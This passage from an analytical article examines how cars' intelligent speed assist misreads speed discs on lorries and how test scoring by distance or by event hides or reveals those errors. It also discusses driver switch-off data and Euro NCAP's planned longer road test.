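All three cars displayed limits that have no legal basis in Britain. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) lists several cases each of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Signs with 5 or 10 on them are common in British car parks and on private land, so the cameras may have read some of these correctly and applied them to the wrong road. The 100 mph cases are harder to explain, but they could be misreadings or come from the German 100 km/h plate on a coach or trailer.

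That last possibility is speculation, because Thatcham's published results do not separate signs on vehicles from other causes, missed signs from misread ones, or camera errors from map errors. The results are good evidence that production cars often display a wrong speed limit, but they do not show how often a sign on a lorry caused the error.

Al-Ani would have the car discard any speed limit that the country does not use. This is easy to implement and would remove every example on Thatcham's list. It would also stop a car in Britain from adopting the 80 or 90 on a French lorry's speed discs, because the highest British limit is 70 mph, but it would not help with these discs in France, where 80 and 90 are ordinary limits.

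### How a false reading affects each score

A car usually misreads a lorry disc between two changes of limit, where Thatcham's definition provides no event for it to fail. It is unclear from the three articles whether Thatcham counted such readings.

On a hypothetical 400 km route with 100 real speed limit changes, a car handles all 100 correctly but picks up a false limit ten times and displays it for 1 km each time.

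| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct by distance | 390 of 400 km, or 97.5% |
| Correct by event, counting only real changes | 100 of 100, or 100% |
| Correct by event, counting each false reading as an extra event | 100 of 110, or 90.9% |

The ten errors lower the car's score by 2.5 percentage points when it is measured by distance, and the car still passes easily. Counting only real changes leaves out the errors and gives the car a perfect score, even though this measure looks stricter. An event count includes the errors only if the tester adds each false reading to the list of events, which makes ten of the 110 events wrong, or 9.1%.

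The distance score also depends on how long the car keeps a limit. If the ten false readings lasted 200 m each, the car would score 99.5%. If they lasted 5 km each, it would score 87.5% and fail. The danger to the traffic behind is much the same in both cases, because a car that brakes for a false limit does so at the start of the error. If the car misread a single disc on a motorway and met no other speed sign for 20 km, as in the earlier French example, that error would use up the entire allowance on a route with 100 km of motorway.

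Distance is still the better measure of how much useful advice the driver gets. For unnecessary braking and false alarms, it would make more sense to also report the number of false readings per 100 km and the size of each error. In the example, there would be 2.5 false readings per 100 km, or one every 40 km, which few drivers would tolerate.

### Whether drivers leave the system on

Thatcham argues that wrong limits lead drivers to switch ISA off. This is plausible, but its published results measure accuracy, not what drivers do. ETSC obtained some evidence in 2020 from the navigation company TomTom, whose phone app could sound a warning when the driver was speeding. Of more than 100,000 drivers, 79% had turned the warning on, and 30% of those had turned it off again. TomTom had no data on their reasons, and ETSC suspected that the sound itself annoyed them. A survey by the carmakers' association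 ACEA estimated a 90% chance that drivers would switch off a system with acoustic warnings, but carmakers had an interest in the outcome.

Better data should exist by now, because the regulation requires manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with ISA switched on and how often drivers override the displayed limit. From July 2024, national authorities had to send the combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years. The figures can show how many drivers reject the system, but not whether they do so because it misread a sign.

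Privacy rules make it harder to find out why a car misread a sign. An ISA system may not keep or transmit data on individual cases of speeding beyond what it needs to work. When a car on a 130 km/h road reads the 90 sticker on a lorry as the limit, it registers the driver as speeding, and the system generally may not keep the record that would reveal the mistake.

Accuracy matters most for systems that do more than sound a warning. ETSC cites an estimate by the British transport laboratory TRL that about 1,300 more people would die each year if all EU cars and vans had ISA that only informs the driver, instead of ISA that gives feedback through the accelerator. A more forceful system can save more lives, but when it gets the limit wrong, the driver has to push against it.

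### Euro NCAP's longer road test

Euro NCAP, the independent body that awards European cars their safety stars, is changing its tests in 2026. According to Autocar, Euro NCAP's engineers used to drive each car for 60 miles (97 km) on mixed roads and then test it on a track. They rated the speed assistance of both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, as "adequate", although Thatcham's event scores for the MG and the i5 differ by 16 percentage points.

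Under the new programme, each car will cover about 1,200 miles (1,900 km) in at least three European countries, while sensors record how its assistance systems respond to signs and road conditions. That is almost five times the distance of the EU approval drive. Auto Express says this will be the first time Euro NCAP checks speed-limit information on the road, which conflicts with Autocar's account of the 60-mile drive. The earlier drive may have been less formal, but neither article explains the difference.

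A longer drive gives rare errors more chance to occur. If a third of the distance is on motorways, the car will overtake nearly 400 lorries under the same assumptions as before. If all of them have discs and the car misreads 1%, it would make about four errors, enough to notice. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing even one would be only about one in three. The result will again depend on the choice of countries, and also on whether Euro NCAP records false readings between changes of limit.

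A direct test would be simple to add to either programme. Testers could put a standard disc on the back of a lorry, have the car follow and overtake it, and check that the displayed limit stays the same. Twenty passes without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than 14%, which is enough to detect a car with no check for signs on vehicles. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 error-free passes, a lot of track driving. The EU regulation already accepts a laboratory procedure for its sign tests if it has proved equivalent, so a manufacturer could replay recordings of hundreds of different lorries to the same software.
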